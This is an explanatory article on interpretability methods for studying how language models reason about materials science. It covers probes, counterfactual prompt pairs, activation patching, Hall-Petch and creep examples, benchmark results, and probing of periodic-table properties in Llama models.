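# Interpretability methods applied to materials-science reasoning in language models

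## What materials questions ask and how researchers look inside a language model

Interpretability research studies what a trained neural network represents and computes, not only what it outputs. In materials science, researchers apply it to language models that answer questions about alloys, crystals and batteries. They want to know whether a model used the physics that makes its answer true or reached the same answer some other way.

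A language model might be asked whether the electrical resistance of a copper wire rises or falls when the wire warms from 20 °C to 100 °C. The resistance rises by a little under a third, and the model can correctly answer "rise" in several ways. It may reproduce the sentence "the resistance of a metal increases with temperature", which probably appeared many times in its training text. It may respond to the wording, since "warms" and "rise" often appear together in ordinary English. Or it may apply the relation between temperature and resistance in metals. Copper is a metal, and the atoms of a warmer metal vibrate more. These vibrations scatter the moving electrons, so the resistance goes up by about 0.4 percent per degree.

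Asking more questions helps, up to a point. The resistance of pure silicon falls as it warms, so a model that relies on the link between "warms" and "rise" will get silicon wrong. But textbooks cover silicon too, so a correct answer may again be recall. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out very different computations, one using features that generalise and the other using brittle shortcuts. Testing outputs alone cannot distinguish them until the shortcut fails. In physics, for example, Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits and then examined their internal states. The models predicted the trajectories accurately but, according to *From Observation to Insight* (2026), consistently failed to internalise Newtonian mechanics.

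Asking the model to explain itself is also not enough to establish how it reached an answer. The reasoning it writes before an answer is output like any other, so researchers have to check it against the model's computation.

### Processing, structure and properties

Most materials questions concern some part of the chain from processing to structure to properties. Processing is what a manufacturer does to the material, such as casting, rolling or heating it. Structure is the resulting arrangement, from the positions of atoms up to the size of the grains, the small crystals that make up most metals. Properties are what an engineer measures and buys the material for, such as strength, conductivity and resistance to corrosion.

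Copper wire shows how processing changes a material's structure, which in turn changes its properties. Pulling a copper rod through a die to make wire fills the crystals with dislocations, which are line-shaped faults in the stacking of the atoms. These faults make the wire stronger but slightly less conductive. Annealing, a controlled heating, removes many of them, making the wire softer and more conductive. An engineer who wants both strength and conductivity has to compromise. A question about drawn wire may mention the die and ask about strength without naming dislocations, so a model that reasons through these steps has to infer their role. Researchers look for this kind of unstated intermediate step in a model's internal states.

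The band gap of a solid is the range of energies that its electrons cannot have, between the states they normally fill and the states in which they can carry current. Copper has no band gap, while silicon has one of about 1.1 electronvolts. Silicon conducts better when warm because heat lifts some electrons across the gap. A crystal structure file is a text file that lists the dimensions and symmetry of a crystal's repeating unit and the element and position of each atom in it. Some language models take these files as input.

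In materials science, a mechanism is the physical process that produces a behaviour, such as diffusion (the migration of atoms through a solid) or the scattering of electrons by vibrating atoms. Interpretability researchers use the same word for a computation inside a network, so readers of papers that combine the two fields have to distinguish the two meanings.

A constitutive law states how a material responds to an input. It may relate strain to stress, temperature to resistivity, or grain size to yield strength, the stress at which a metal begins to deform permanently. Such laws are seldom as simple as the copper example suggests. *LEIA* (Yang, Cao and Buehler, 2026), a paper on simulating engineered materials, notes that real materials have nonlinear constitutive laws and an internal state that depends on their history. The laws also hold only within limits. Copper's resistance stops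 falling in step with temperature near absolute zero. Silicon heavily doped with impurity atoms can behave like a metal at room temperature, so knowing that a material is silicon isn't enough to conclude that its resistance falls when it is heated.

### How researchers explained earlier predictive models

Materials researchers were trying to explain machine-learning models well before they had language models. They usually started with a table that had a row for each material and a column for each descriptor, a number chosen by a person, such as the average electronegativity of the elements in a compound or the spread in their number of valence electrons. *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Materials Science and Chemistry* (Oviedo, Lavista Ferres and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers fitted a model to such a table and then ranked the columns by their contribution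 to the prediction. A linear model has a coefficient for each descriptor. With a decision tree, researchers looked at which descriptors the tree splits the data on to see which ones affect the band gap. For less transparent models they used SHAP, a method that approximates the model around one prediction with a simple linear model and reads off the coefficients.

These rankings have known faults. Oviedo and colleagues explain that common importance scores favour continuous descriptors over categorical ones. When several descriptors carry nearly the same information, a fitting method may keep one arbitrarily and discard the rest. If a researcher removes an important descriptor, a correlated one may compensate and hide the loss. Oviedo and colleagues also warn that a ranking explains the model but gives no causal account of the material. If electronegativity ranks first, researchers still need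 an experiment to test whether it affects the material's properties.

Korolev and Protsenko (2023), in *Toward Accurate Interpretable Predictions of Materials Properties within Transformer Language Models*, applied the ranking approach to text. They used software to turn crystal structures into readable descriptions, then took a language model already trained on the materials literature and trained it further to classify the descriptions. The model outperformed a leading graph-based network on four of five properties. They then ranked the words in each description by their influence on the band-gap classification and checked the rankings by deleting the top words. With the best of four ranking methods, the deletion removed nearly all of the classifier's confidence for only 49 percent of the test descriptions. The figure was 25 percent with SHAP, and 8 and 2 percent with two gradient-based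 methods.

The approach is even more limited for a model that answers free-text questions, because the network forms its own descriptors during training and they don't appear in the input. The relation that matters may also be missing from the prompt, as in the copper question, which doesn't mention electrons or vibrations. Suppose a ranking shows that "copper" and "warms" had the most influence on the answer. That would be evidence against the model attending only to "warms", but it wouldn't show whether the model recalled the textbook sentence or applied the relation, since both would depend on the same two words. Barez and colleagues likewise note that methods that rank inputs identify what matters to a prediction but not what the model does with it. To learn that, researchers have to examine what happens inside the model between the input and the output.

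### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. "Copper" may be one token, while a rarer term such as "martensite" may take several. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers.

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, has an attention component and a feed-forward component. The attention component brings in information from other tokens, so the list for "resistance" can include information from "copper" and "wire". The feed-forward component then transforms each token's list separately, and researchers have traced some of the retrieval of stored facts to this step. Both components add their results to the existing list instead of replacing it. A token's list at a given layer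 is called a hidden state. Researchers also call it the residual stream at that point, because it is the running sum of everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every entry in its vocabulary and uses the scores to select the next token.

The information that determines whether the answer is "rise" or "fall" has to reach the final token's hidden state before the model answers. It may first appear several layers earlier, at "copper" or "warms". Researchers who study hidden states therefore have to choose both a layer and a token, and a negative result at one place is only weak evidence about the others.

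Individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, still a hypothesis for large models, is that networks store more concepts than they have numbers by letting the concepts overlap. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the internal states that respond to an identifiable concept. Looking for them requires access to the internal states, which outsiders have only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters.

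### What the internal evidence can show

Research on hidden states produces three kinds of evidence, which papers do not always distinguish. Buehler (2026), in *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model*, separates them for materials questions. Information is decodable if a researcher can read it from a hidden state. It is law-following if the state changes as the physics requires when the physical input changes. The model causally uses the information if changing the state changes the answer.

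Decodability is the easiest to test, and researchers have several tools for it. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a known quantity from hidden states, such as the band gap of the compound in the prompt. A vocabulary readout translates a hidden state into a ranking of words from the model's vocabulary. The Jacobian lens is a recent version that first uses an averaged derivative matrix to map a middle-layer state to final-layer coordinates, so that the ranking reflects what the state tends to make the model write. These readouts work mainly on single tokens, and Barez and colleagues caution that a fragment of a longer term may leave the concept unclear. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite hidden states as combinations of a few active features from a large set. Researchers don't need to list concepts in advance, but they must then work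 out what each feature responds to.

If a probe predicts the band gap well for compounds it has not seen, the hidden states contain information from which the band gap can be estimated. This does not show that the model represents the band gap itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can score well by memorising word identities. A probe that separates metals from semiconductors, for example, may have learned little more than a list of names. A low score is also inconclusive, because the hidden states may contain the information in a form that a linear probe misses.

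The larger gap is between information being present in the hidden state and the model using it. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so information can remain there after the model has used it, or without the model ever needing it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* tested this in small models trained on nested brackets, where the correct structure is fully known.

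In this 2026 experiment, probes could still decode nesting depth and the distance between brackets on unfamiliar sequences, but removing the directions the probes had found barely changed the model's behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar result for Google's Gemma in a test of risky choices after gains and losses. A linear readout could identify whether an earlier outcome counted as realised, but shifting the hidden states along the same direction did not reliably change the model's choices.

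To look for evidence that a model follows a physical law, researchers compare its hidden states on a counterfactual prompt pair, two prompts that are identical except for one controlled change. In one prompt the wire warms, and in the other it cools. A second pair makes the same change for pure silicon, whose resistance should move in the opposite direction. If the model responds only to the words "warms" and "cools", its hidden states should shift in the same way for both materials. If it takes the material into account, the part of the shift that concerns resistance should reverse for silicon.

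This is a stricter test than decoding, because much of what could mislead a probe is the same in both prompts and so cancels out. Buehler turned to it after finding that comparison of the numbers in the prompts could equally well explain an apparent grouping of states by physical mechanism. But a shift in the right direction does not show that the model has the right size for the effect, or the right range over which the law holds. When the researcher supplies the law, as Buehler did, the test shows more about whether the model can apply a relation it is given than about whether it would have used that relation unaided. The shift also may not influence the model's answer.

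Researchers test whether hidden states influence a model's output by changing them. In activation patching, they replace a hidden state in one run with the state from another run, or with a computed one, and observe the output. For example, a researcher could take a state from the silicon prompt, put it in the corresponding place in the copper prompt, and see whether the answer changes from "rise" to "fall". In steering, researchers add a chosen vector to the hidden states to push the output in a given direction. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, treats finding the relevant part of a model and manipulating it as separate stages. This separation matters in practice because, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports, the features most closely aligned with a probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

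If the patch flips the answer, something in that state affects the model's choice. The flip doesn't show what, because the silicon and copper states differ in more than electrical behaviour, and the patch may only have swapped one material's name for the other's. If the answer stays the same, the model may still use the information, because another pathway can carry a second copy. The bracket result is less conclusive for the same reason. Barez and colleagues add that changing a behaviour through an intervention achieves much less than identifying precisely how the model produces it, and that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another.

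An internal state can causally affect a model's answer without representing the physics correctly. If a model answers "rise" because the prompt contains "warms", that association causes the answer, and a well-targeted patch would flip it just as cleanly. An intervention is evidence of physical reasoning when the state that controls the answer also changes as the physical law requires, including for materials where the familiar wording suggests the wrong answer.

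## Choosing the claim, the model and the prompts under engineering constraints

Before examining a model's internal states, the researcher picks a physical law, writes down what should happen if the model follows it, chooses a model, checks that it can answer the questions, and writes the prompts. Engineering complicates all of these steps, because a single change to a material, such as altering the grain size of steel, can improve one property and damage another.

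### A claim that could be false

A metal deforms permanently when dislocations move through its grains. The boundary between two grains blocks them, because the crystal on the other side points in a different direction. Finer grains mean more boundaries and therefore a higher yield strength. The Hall-Petch relation expresses this as a formula:

yield strength = s0 + k/√d

Here d is the average grain diameter, s0 is the stress that moves dislocations inside the grains, and k measures how much the grain boundaries add to the strength. Common textbook values for mild steel are s0 = 70 MPa and k = 0.74 MPa·m^0.5. At 100 micrometres, √d is 0.01 m^0.5, so the boundaries contribute 74 MPa and the strength is 144 MPa. Refining the grains to 25 micrometres halves √d, which doubles the boundaries' contribution to 148 MPa and raises the strength to 218 MPa.

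These values are reasonable but not universal. *Ductile-to-Brittle Transition and Brittle Fracture Stress of Ultrafine-Grained Low-Carbon Steel* implies a k of about 0.68. *Comparison of Microstructure and Mechanical Properties*, a study of ship plate, uses an s0 of 53 MPa and a k equivalent to 0.55, which would give 108 and 163 MPa. The size of the change depends on the constants, though its direction is the same in every case, so a prompt for a numerical answer should include them.

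At high temperature, finer grains can be a disadvantage because they can speed up creep, which is slow deformation under a steady load, often well below the yield strength. In Coble creep, atoms diffuse along the grain boundaries, and the creep rate is proportional to 1/d³, where d is the grain size. Reducing the grain size from 100 to 25 micrometres makes the steel 50% stronger at room temperature, but it also multiplies the creep rate by 4³, or 64, in a hot, lightly loaded part where Coble creep dominates.

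A good claim to test names the model, the place in the model and the expected change, so that a result could contradict it. "The model understands grain refinement" is a poor claim because it's unclear what result would do so. For example, suppose the grain size in a prompt falls from 100 to 25 micrometres. At a chosen layer, the hidden state of the last token before the answer should shift towards "rise" if the question is about yield strength, and towards "fall" if it is about how long the part lasts under Coble creep. If the prompt changes something with no physical effect, the state should shift towards neither.

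### A model that researchers can read and that knows the answers

The model has to be open-weight, and it helps if other people have already built tools for it. Buehler used Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing the features of language models, hosts a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features for this model. *jspace lenses*, published by the Hugging Face user solarkyle, provides Jacobian lenses for five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 E4B. Ready-made tools save computing time, but their makers did not fit them for metallurgy, so the researcher still has to check that they work on text about steel.

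Small models are easy to examine but often answer fewer materials-science questions correctly. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,340 problems from ten college textbooks, each with a number or a formula as its answer. One problem is to find the yield strength a spring steel needs to store a given amount of elastic energy. Numerical answers within 5 percent count as correct. On the questions without images, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.22 percent and the closed GPT-5 scored 75.02 percent. However, DeepSeek-R1 has hundreds of billions of parameters, so few research groups can run it and change its internal states. Among the smaller open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B scored 44.88 percent, Gemma 3 27B scored 38.83 percent and Gemma 3 4B scored 12.39 percent.

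These models date from 2024 and 2025, and we can infer little about Gemma 4 from their scores. The gap between large and small models still matters for study design. If a model cannot answer a question, it is unsurprising when researchers fail to find the relevant physics in its internal states. But a small model that cannot calculate the answer to a textbook problem may still correctly predict whether strength rises or falls with grain size. An interpretability study can start with these simpler questions about the direction of an effect.

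Zhang and colleagues also found that gaps in domain knowledge, arithmetic errors and misread problems were the main causes of failure on text questions. A researcher can remove the arithmetic by asking for the direction of a change instead of a number, and can often fix a misreading by rewording the prompt, but cannot test unaided recall of knowledge the model lacks. Asking the model to check its own work is not a reliable remedy. Across five models, self-correction improved 233 answers but made 342 worse, most often because the model wrongly found fault with a correct solution.

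Much stronger models also have trouble with specific materials. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories*, tested eleven model deployments, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The first part, M1, has 200 tasks that the models answer without tools or retrieved documents. Most are about aluminium alloys and high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in similar proportions. Each task specifies a composition, a processing route and the state of the specimen, and the model must give several answers, such as a particle size, a comparison with another specimen and the mechanism responsible.

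The models completed only 13.5 to 19.0 percent of the M1 tasks (27 to 38 of 200), but their mean scores with partial credit were 58.59 to 68.75 percent. Each task has between five and six scored items on average, each graded from 0 to 5, and counts as a success only if the answer meets that task's own conditions, such as minimum grades on designated items. An answer with the right mechanism but a badly wrong particle size can therefore earn many marks and still fail.

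The breakdown by question type is more useful for choosing prompts. When a task supplied the inputs for a calculation, the models scored 92.38 to 99.05 percent. When they had to predict a number for a described material, they scored 22.74 to 31.21 percent. Of 136 tasks that asked for both predictions and mechanisms, each model gave accurate numbers and a good explanation in only one to four. The numerical results are more reliable, because code checked the numbers while another language model graded the explanations. A metallurgist would probably get some of the predictions wrong too, since each reference value comes from a particular published experiment. But the results show that a sound explanation of a mechanism is weak evidence that the model can predict the quantity involved.

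The researcher also has to decide whether to state the law in the prompt. A capable model will probably answer correctly if the prompt includes the Hall-Petch relation and its constants. It will make more mistakes if it gets only the two grain sizes and has to recall the law. A study can include both kinds of prompt but should report their results separately.

Before examining hidden states, the researcher should run every prompt through the chosen model in several wordings and with the answer options in different orders. If the answer changes from "rise" to "fall" when the wording changes, there is no stable behaviour to explain. Repeating identical prompts also matters, even for strong models. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra for the same numbers three times under identical conditions, and the three answers fell within the margin that earns the top grade in only seven of nineteen cases.

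### Writing the prompt pairs

The basic prompt might read: "The average grain size of a mild steel bar changes from 100 to 25 micrometres. Its composition, processing route and dislocation density stay the same. At room temperature, does its yield strength rise, fall or stay the same?" The second prompt swaps the two numbers, so that the grain size changes "from 25 to 100 micrometres", and is otherwise identical.

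That order is a problem because the model might be responding only to the second number being smaller, which is why Buehler had to rule out number comparison as an explanation. In the Hall-Petch pair, the larger grain size gives the lower strength (144 MPa at 100 micrometres, 218 MPa at 25 micrometres). The pair therefore exposes a model that matches large numbers with large answers, but not one that has learned to answer "rise" whenever a number drops. Detecting that second shortcut requires further pairs that keep the numbers and change the physics.

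| Change in the prompt | Question | Correct answer | Answer if the result follows the number | Answer if finer grains are always better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain size, 100 to 25 micrometres | Yield strength at room temperature | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Grain size, 100 to 25 micrometres | Time to stretch by 1 percent under Coble creep | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Dislocation density, 100 to 25 trillion per square metre | Yield strength at room temperature | Falls | Falls | No prediction |
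| Thickness of the bar's paper label, 100 to 25 micrometres | Yield strength at room temperature | Stays the same | Falls | No prediction |
| Grain size, 0.1 millimetres to 25 micrometres | Yield strength at room temperature | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Each row also has a partner with the change reversed. The creep question is about a time instead of a rate because the creep rate rises as the grains shrink, just as yield strength does. If the question were about the rate, a model could pass both tests with the rule "finer grains, so rise". The dislocation row works because dislocations obstruct one another. Their contribution to strength grows with the square root of their density, so a fourfold drop in density halves that contribution. The paper label has the same numbers and units as the grain size but no effect on the steel. In the last row, the number goes up as the grain gets smaller.

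No shortcut in the table gets every row right. A model that answers "rise" whenever the number drops and "fall" whenever it grows would get only the first row right, the only row many people would think to write. The label row needs "stay the same" as an option. Without it, the model must choose between two wrong answers, and the researcher may mistake an arbitrary preference for a belief about labels.

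The researcher should then repeat the set with other numbers, such as 80 and 20 or 36 and 9, and with other materials. Otherwise the result may depend on how the model handles "100" and "25" in particular.

### How engineering constraints mislead a study

A test that checks only the direction of change can miss a serious error in units. Suppose the model puts the grain size in millimetres into the formula but uses the k that belongs with metres. It gets strengths of 72.3 and 74.7 MPa instead of 144 and 218 MPa. The strength still rises, so the model passes, although the effect is about thirty times too small. This mistake is easy to make because published values of k use different units. The ship-plate study gives k as 17.4, in units based on millimetres. *Strengthening a Medium-Carbon Low-Alloy Steel by Nanosized Grains* gives 455, in units based on micrometres. Converted to units based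 on metres, these are 0.55 and 0.455, so the second steel has the smaller coefficient despite its much larger published value.

The control has two parts. The first is to restate the same physical change in different units and check that the answer and the hidden-state shift both stay nearly the same. This also stops a probe for grain size from succeeding by reading the printed number. The second is to ask about the size of the effect, for example whether the strength rises by about 2, 74 or 2,000 MPa. Dong and colleagues found that models often get magnitudes wrong even when their explanations are good. In an aluminium alloy with clusters of titanium carbide particles, the measured distance between clusters was 6 micrometres. GPT-6 Astra estimated 0.5 micrometres and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated 2, though both correctly described how the particles strengthen the metal.

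For four alloy compositions, a DeepSeek model predicted a temperature offset of −40 K each time, while the reference values were +61, +55, +36 and +5 K. The average magnitude was almost exactly right, but every sign was wrong. A study therefore needs to score direction and magnitude separately, because comparing average absolute values would have hidden the sign errors.

**Ranges of validity.** The Hall-Petch formula puts no upper limit on strength. With the mild-steel constants, it predicts 7,470 MPa at a grain size of 10 nanometres and 14,870 MPa at 2.5 nanometres. *Effect of Surface Mechanical Treatments on the Microstructure-Property-Performance of Engineering Alloys* describes the relation as effective for grains between 1 micrometre and 1 millimetre. In real metals, strength usually levels off or starts to fall somewhere near 10 nanometres. *Mechanical Properties and Deformation Behavior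 of Superhard Lightweight Nanocrystalline Ceramics* explains that such small grains have little room for dislocations to form and pile up. Instead, the grain boundaries, which make up much of the material at that size, begin to slide.

A study that uses only 100 and 25 micrometres cannot distinguish a model that has learned only the formula from one that has also learned the range where it applies. *LAWFUL*, by Chen, Parker and Arora, describes this as a general gap in interpretability work on physical laws, where researchers have no test of whether the part of the network they identify works throughout the law's domain of validity. In the steel example, the control is another pair with the same fourfold change, from 10 to 2.5 nanometres. If the hidden state still moves towards higher strength, the model is probably extending the formula beyond its range.

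The researcher can make the same mistake by using the formula as the answer key, and would then mark a well-informed model wrong. The turning point is also uncertain. *Influence of Temperature on Mechanical Properties of Nanocrystalline 316L Stainless Steel* puts it at 7.7 nanometres, but that figure comes from a computer simulation that stretched the metal far faster than ordinary laboratory tests do. Yu, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Oxygen nanoclustering evades inverse Hall-Petch softening*, report a way to avoid the softening altogether. It is safer to choose pairs well away from the turning point and to have a metallurgist check the key.

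The creep law also has limits, so a prompt that specifies only "at high temperature" has no single correct numerical answer. At higher stresses, creep by dislocation movement takes over and depends much less on grain size. If atoms diffuse mainly through the grains rather than along their boundaries, the rate varies as 1/d², so the same refinement multiplies the rate by 16 instead of 64.

**Processing history.** Manufacturers don't change grain size alone. Rolling followed by annealing can refine the grains, but both steps also change the dislocation density. If one prompt describes a "rolled" bar with fine grains and the other an "annealed" bar with coarse grains, the model can answer from the word "rolled" without using the grain size. The basic prompt above avoids this by fixing the processing route and the dislocation density. A second set of prompts should fix the grain size and vary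 the route, to show how much the route alone changes the hidden state.

A steel's processing history can change what "grain size" means. Rapid cooling turns some steels into martensite, a hard structure in which each original grain divides into blocks and thinner laths. *Effects of Nb Content on the Microstructure and Mechanical Properties* uses block width as the grain size, with a coefficient equivalent to 0.12 MPa·m^0.5. For blocks 0.58 micrometres wide, this gives a contribution to strength of about 158 MPa, whereas the mild-steel coefficient would give about 970 MPa. A researcher who labels both block width in martensitic steels and grain size in ordinary steels as "grain size" will train a probe on two different quantities.

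Models also make mistakes about a material's processing history. In a part of their benchmark that allowed literature searches, Dong and colleagues asked how much a heat treatment had strengthened an alloy. Claude Fable 5.1 found the correct final strength, 386 MPa, but compared it with 320 MPa, a baseline from a different comparison, instead of the alloy's own starting strength of 299 MPa. Checking only the final strength would have missed the error. Prompts that include two similar specimens, only one of which is relevant, can expose this confusion.

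*The Effect of Different Thermal Treatment on the Allotropic fcc↔hcp Transformation* lists four main sources of strength in metals: grain boundaries, dislocations, foreign atoms dissolved in the crystal, and small particles called precipitates. A steel can therefore reach a strength of 218 MPa with 25-micrometre grains, or with 100-micrometre grains and another 74 MPa from dislocations. If a probe predicts 218 MPa in both cases, the hidden state contains information about strength, but the researcher cannot conclude that it represents grain-boundary strengthening.

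One control matches prompts on final strength and varies the mechanism that produces it. Another combines two mechanisms with opposite effects on strength. For example, a treatment that refines the grains, adding 74 MPa, and removes dislocations, subtracting 100 MPa, leaves the steel 26 MPa weaker. A model that uses only the grain effect will answer "rise". Such combinations can be hard even for leading models. In one M1 task, a cold-rolled alloy was changing its crystal structure and growing new grains at the same time. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol were all accurate to within five percentage points on the crystal structure. The new grains filled 57.8 percent of the metal, but the models estimated 50, 80 and 25 percent, respectively.

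**Conflicting requirements.** Engineers rarely want only strength. Suppose a part needs a yield strength of at least 200 MPa at room temperature and must creep no more than 40 times as fast in service as the steel with 100-micrometre grains. Its grains can be at most about 32 micrometres to meet the strength requirement and must be at least about 29 to meet the creep requirement, so a grain size of 30 micrometres works. If the engineer tightens the creep limit to 10 times that steel's rate, the grains must be at least 46 micrometres, and no grain size meets both requirements.

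If the model recommends 25 micrometres for this part, it may have left out creep or included it with the wrong exponent. A correct recommendation of 30 is equally ambiguous, because the model may have picked a middle value from the list. The control is to change one limit at a time and keep the materials data fixed. When only the creep limit changes from 40 to 10, the correct answer changes from "30 micrometres" to "none", and any change in the hidden state comes from the creep requirement. The prompts should include cases like this, with no valid answer, because models often answer as if a solution exists.

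Asking for the supporting numbers can also help. Dong and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Fable 5.1 chose the correct heat treatment, but the strengths it predicted did not support that choice because they fell below the stated minimum, a shortfall the model acknowledged.

### Fixing the analysis before seeing results

A language model with 40 layers produces 1,200 hidden states for a 30-token prompt. If none of them carried the relevant information, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would still flag about 60. A researcher who searches them all and reports the best one will nearly always have a result that appears to show physical knowledge. The usual remedy is to choose the layer, the token and the measure of change on one group of prompts, then test the claim once on a second group.

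The second group should contain different laws or materials, not just new wordings. Forty versions of the Hall-Petch question all test one law, and a probe can learn the vocabulary of grain refinement from any of them. Buehler tested 60 relations, including physically neutral ones and laws that run in both directions, which makes it harder for a quirk of one topic to produce the overall result.

The written plan should also say how to handle prompts that the model answers incorrectly. Dropping them is reasonable if the question is how the model reaches correct answers, but the researcher has to report how many were dropped, because a result that holds for 12 of 60 laws is much narrower than one that holds for 55. The dropped prompts are worth analysing separately, since the hidden state may move the right way even when the answer is wrong. The plan should also name the result that would count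 against the claim. In the steel example, the claim fails if changing the thickness of the paper label moves the hidden state towards "rise" or "fall" about as far as changing the grain size does.

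## Probing hidden states for elements and material properties

Once the prompts are ready, researchers usually examine the hidden states with probes first, because probes are quick to train and easy to score.

### Fitting a probe

Take the prompt "Al's atomic number is". The researcher runs the model on it and saves the hidden state of one token at one layer. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, this state is a list of about 8,000 numbers. If h stands for the list, a linear probe is the formula

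prediction = W h + b

For a numerical property, W holds one weight for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the products, and adds the constant b. For a category, such as metal or non-metal, W has a separate row of weights for each option, and the probe predicts the option with the highest total.

The language model itself does not change. The researcher adjusts only W and b, so that the predictions match the known values on a set of training prompts. One common method, ridge regression, chooses the weights that minimise

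sum of (true value − prediction)² + α × sum of squared weights

where the researcher sets α. The second term discourages large weights, which matters because a hidden state has far more numbers than most materials datasets have elements. With 8,000 weights and one prompt for each of 50 elements, some choice of W will almost always reproduce any 50 values exactly, including 50 telephone numbers. A good fit to the training prompts is therefore no evidence at all, and researchers score the probe on prompts they kept back.

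The usual score for a numerical property is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from always predicting the average. A perfect probe scores 1, one that only matches that baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Some studies instead report the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which has the same unit as the property and gives extra weight to large errors.

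The researcher also has to choose which token and layer to probe. Llama and similar models pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the state of the last token, here "is", can reflect the whole prompt. At "Al", the prompt has not yet named a property, so a probe there tests what the model retrieves about aluminium whichever property the prompt names later.

Researchers normally train a separate probe on each layer and compare the scores. A probe that combined several layers might be more accurate, but it would hide where in the model the information becomes accessible. *Echoes of BERT* (2025), a study of grammatical information in language models, probes layers one at a time for this reason. The same reasoning favours simple probes. A large neural network used as a probe can extract information that a linear formula misses, but it may also do some of the calculation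 that the researcher wants to credit to the language model.

### Splits and controls

Suppose a researcher writes 11 prompts about each of 50 elements and tests a probe for atomic number using five-fold cross-validation, which divides the prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. If the division is random, then for each test prompt about aluminium, on average about eight of the other ten aluminium prompts are in the training set. The probe only has to identify the element as aluminium and repeat the atomic number it saw in training, 13.

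The remedy is to put all prompts about an element in the same set, so that the probe trains on 40 elements and is tested on the other ten. It can then succeed only if the states vary with atomic number in some regular way. For compounds, the researcher should put all prompts about one composition in the same set, whether they say "barium titanate" or "BaTiO3". Nearly identical compositions cause the same problem. Testing the probe on an alloy with 31 percent aluminium reveals very little if it has trained on the alloy with 30 percent.

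Shuffled labels show how much of a probe's score comes from the probe and the split instead of from the property. The researcher reassigns the true values at random, trains the same kind of probe again, and subtracts the new score from the original to get the selectivity. This control can reveal a faulty split if all prompts about an element share one random value, because a probe that merely recognises elements will then score well on meaningless labels. If each prompt gets its own random value, the control will score near zero even when the split is faulty.

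These safeguards are standard in other areas of interpretability. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, a blog post about probing for positive and negative adjectives, mikkeyboi trained a probe on 144 prompts, tested it on 48 others that used none of the same adjectives, and trained a second probe on shuffled labels.

A probe can pass both tests and still reveal little about the model, because the property may be easy to guess from the chemical formula in the input. Fluorides, for example, tend to have wide band gaps, and mixtures of metals usually have none. A composition-only baseline measures how accurate such guesses are. It predicts the property without the language model, using the fractions of each element or averages such as the mean electronegativity. If the probe does no better than this baseline, the hidden states may encode only the formula.

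Composition alone also does not determine every material property. Diamond and graphite both have the formula C, but diamond has a band gap of about 5.5 electronvolts and graphite has none. If the prompt gives only the formula, a probe cannot tell them apart, however much information about carbon the model encodes.

### The first 50 elements in Llama

The most detailed probing study in this area, *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?* (Lei and Cooper, 2025), examined Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. It covered only the first 50 elements because the 7B model sometimes got facts about heavier ones wrong. For each element and property, it used 11 prompts for the model to continue, such as "The atomic number of Al is", and 11 questions, such as "What is the atomic number of Al?"

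Lei and Cooper first plotted the 70B model's last-token hidden states on a two-dimensional map. In the first layer, prompts with the same wording lay close together regardless of the element. By layer 50 of 80, the 11 prompts about each element formed a tight cluster, and clusters of chemically similar elements lay near each other, although the prompts had asked only for atomic number. They treat the map as a source of hypotheses because the mapping method is sensitive to its settings.

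They then trained linear probes on every layer in two ways. Regression probes treated a property as a number, and classification probes treated it as a set of separate categories. Period (the row of the periodic table) and group (the column) can be treated either way. The regression probes already scored well in the middle layers, in some cases better than in the final ones. The classification probes for period and group reached an accuracy of about 1.0 in the final layers, but only about 0.7 for period and 0.6 for group in the middle layers. Probes that classified elements more broadly, as metals or non-metals, did as well in the middle layers as in the final ones, or better.

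Lei and Cooper conclude that the middle layers hold the properties as continuous quantities and that later layers sharpen the boundaries between categories. Most of the mistakes at layer 40 of the 70B model fell in neighbouring categories, which supports this conclusion. But R² and accuracy also measure different things. A regression probe that put all 50 elements exactly one group too high would have an R² of about 0.97, while a classifier with the same errors would have an accuracy of zero.

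The second score is often the relevant one for chemists, because an error of one group is enough to confuse highly reactive fluorine with nearly inert neon.

The way a model writes numbers also affects probing results. On group classification, Llama 2 7B scored below 0.4 and Llama 3.1 8B scored above 0.8, although their regression scores were similar. Lei and Cooper suggest that tokenisation is responsible. Llama 2 splits "12" into "1" and "2", while Llama 3 has a single token for every number below 1,000. The last hidden state before the answer predicts only the next token, and the group number begins with 1 for 32 of the 50 elements. A Llama 2 state that is about to produce "1" may therefore look much the same for hydrogen in group 1 and zinc in group 12. Llama 2's lower accuracy may not mean that it encodes less chemistry.

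Prompt wording had a similar effect. Lei and Cooper found that questions gave lower R² than continuation prompts in the later layers, and that the gap widened with depth in 12 of 15 combinations of model and property. The gap widened more slowly in the larger models. After a question such as "What is the atomic number of Al?", the model's next token is usually "The", so the last token's hidden state does not yet need to encode the number.

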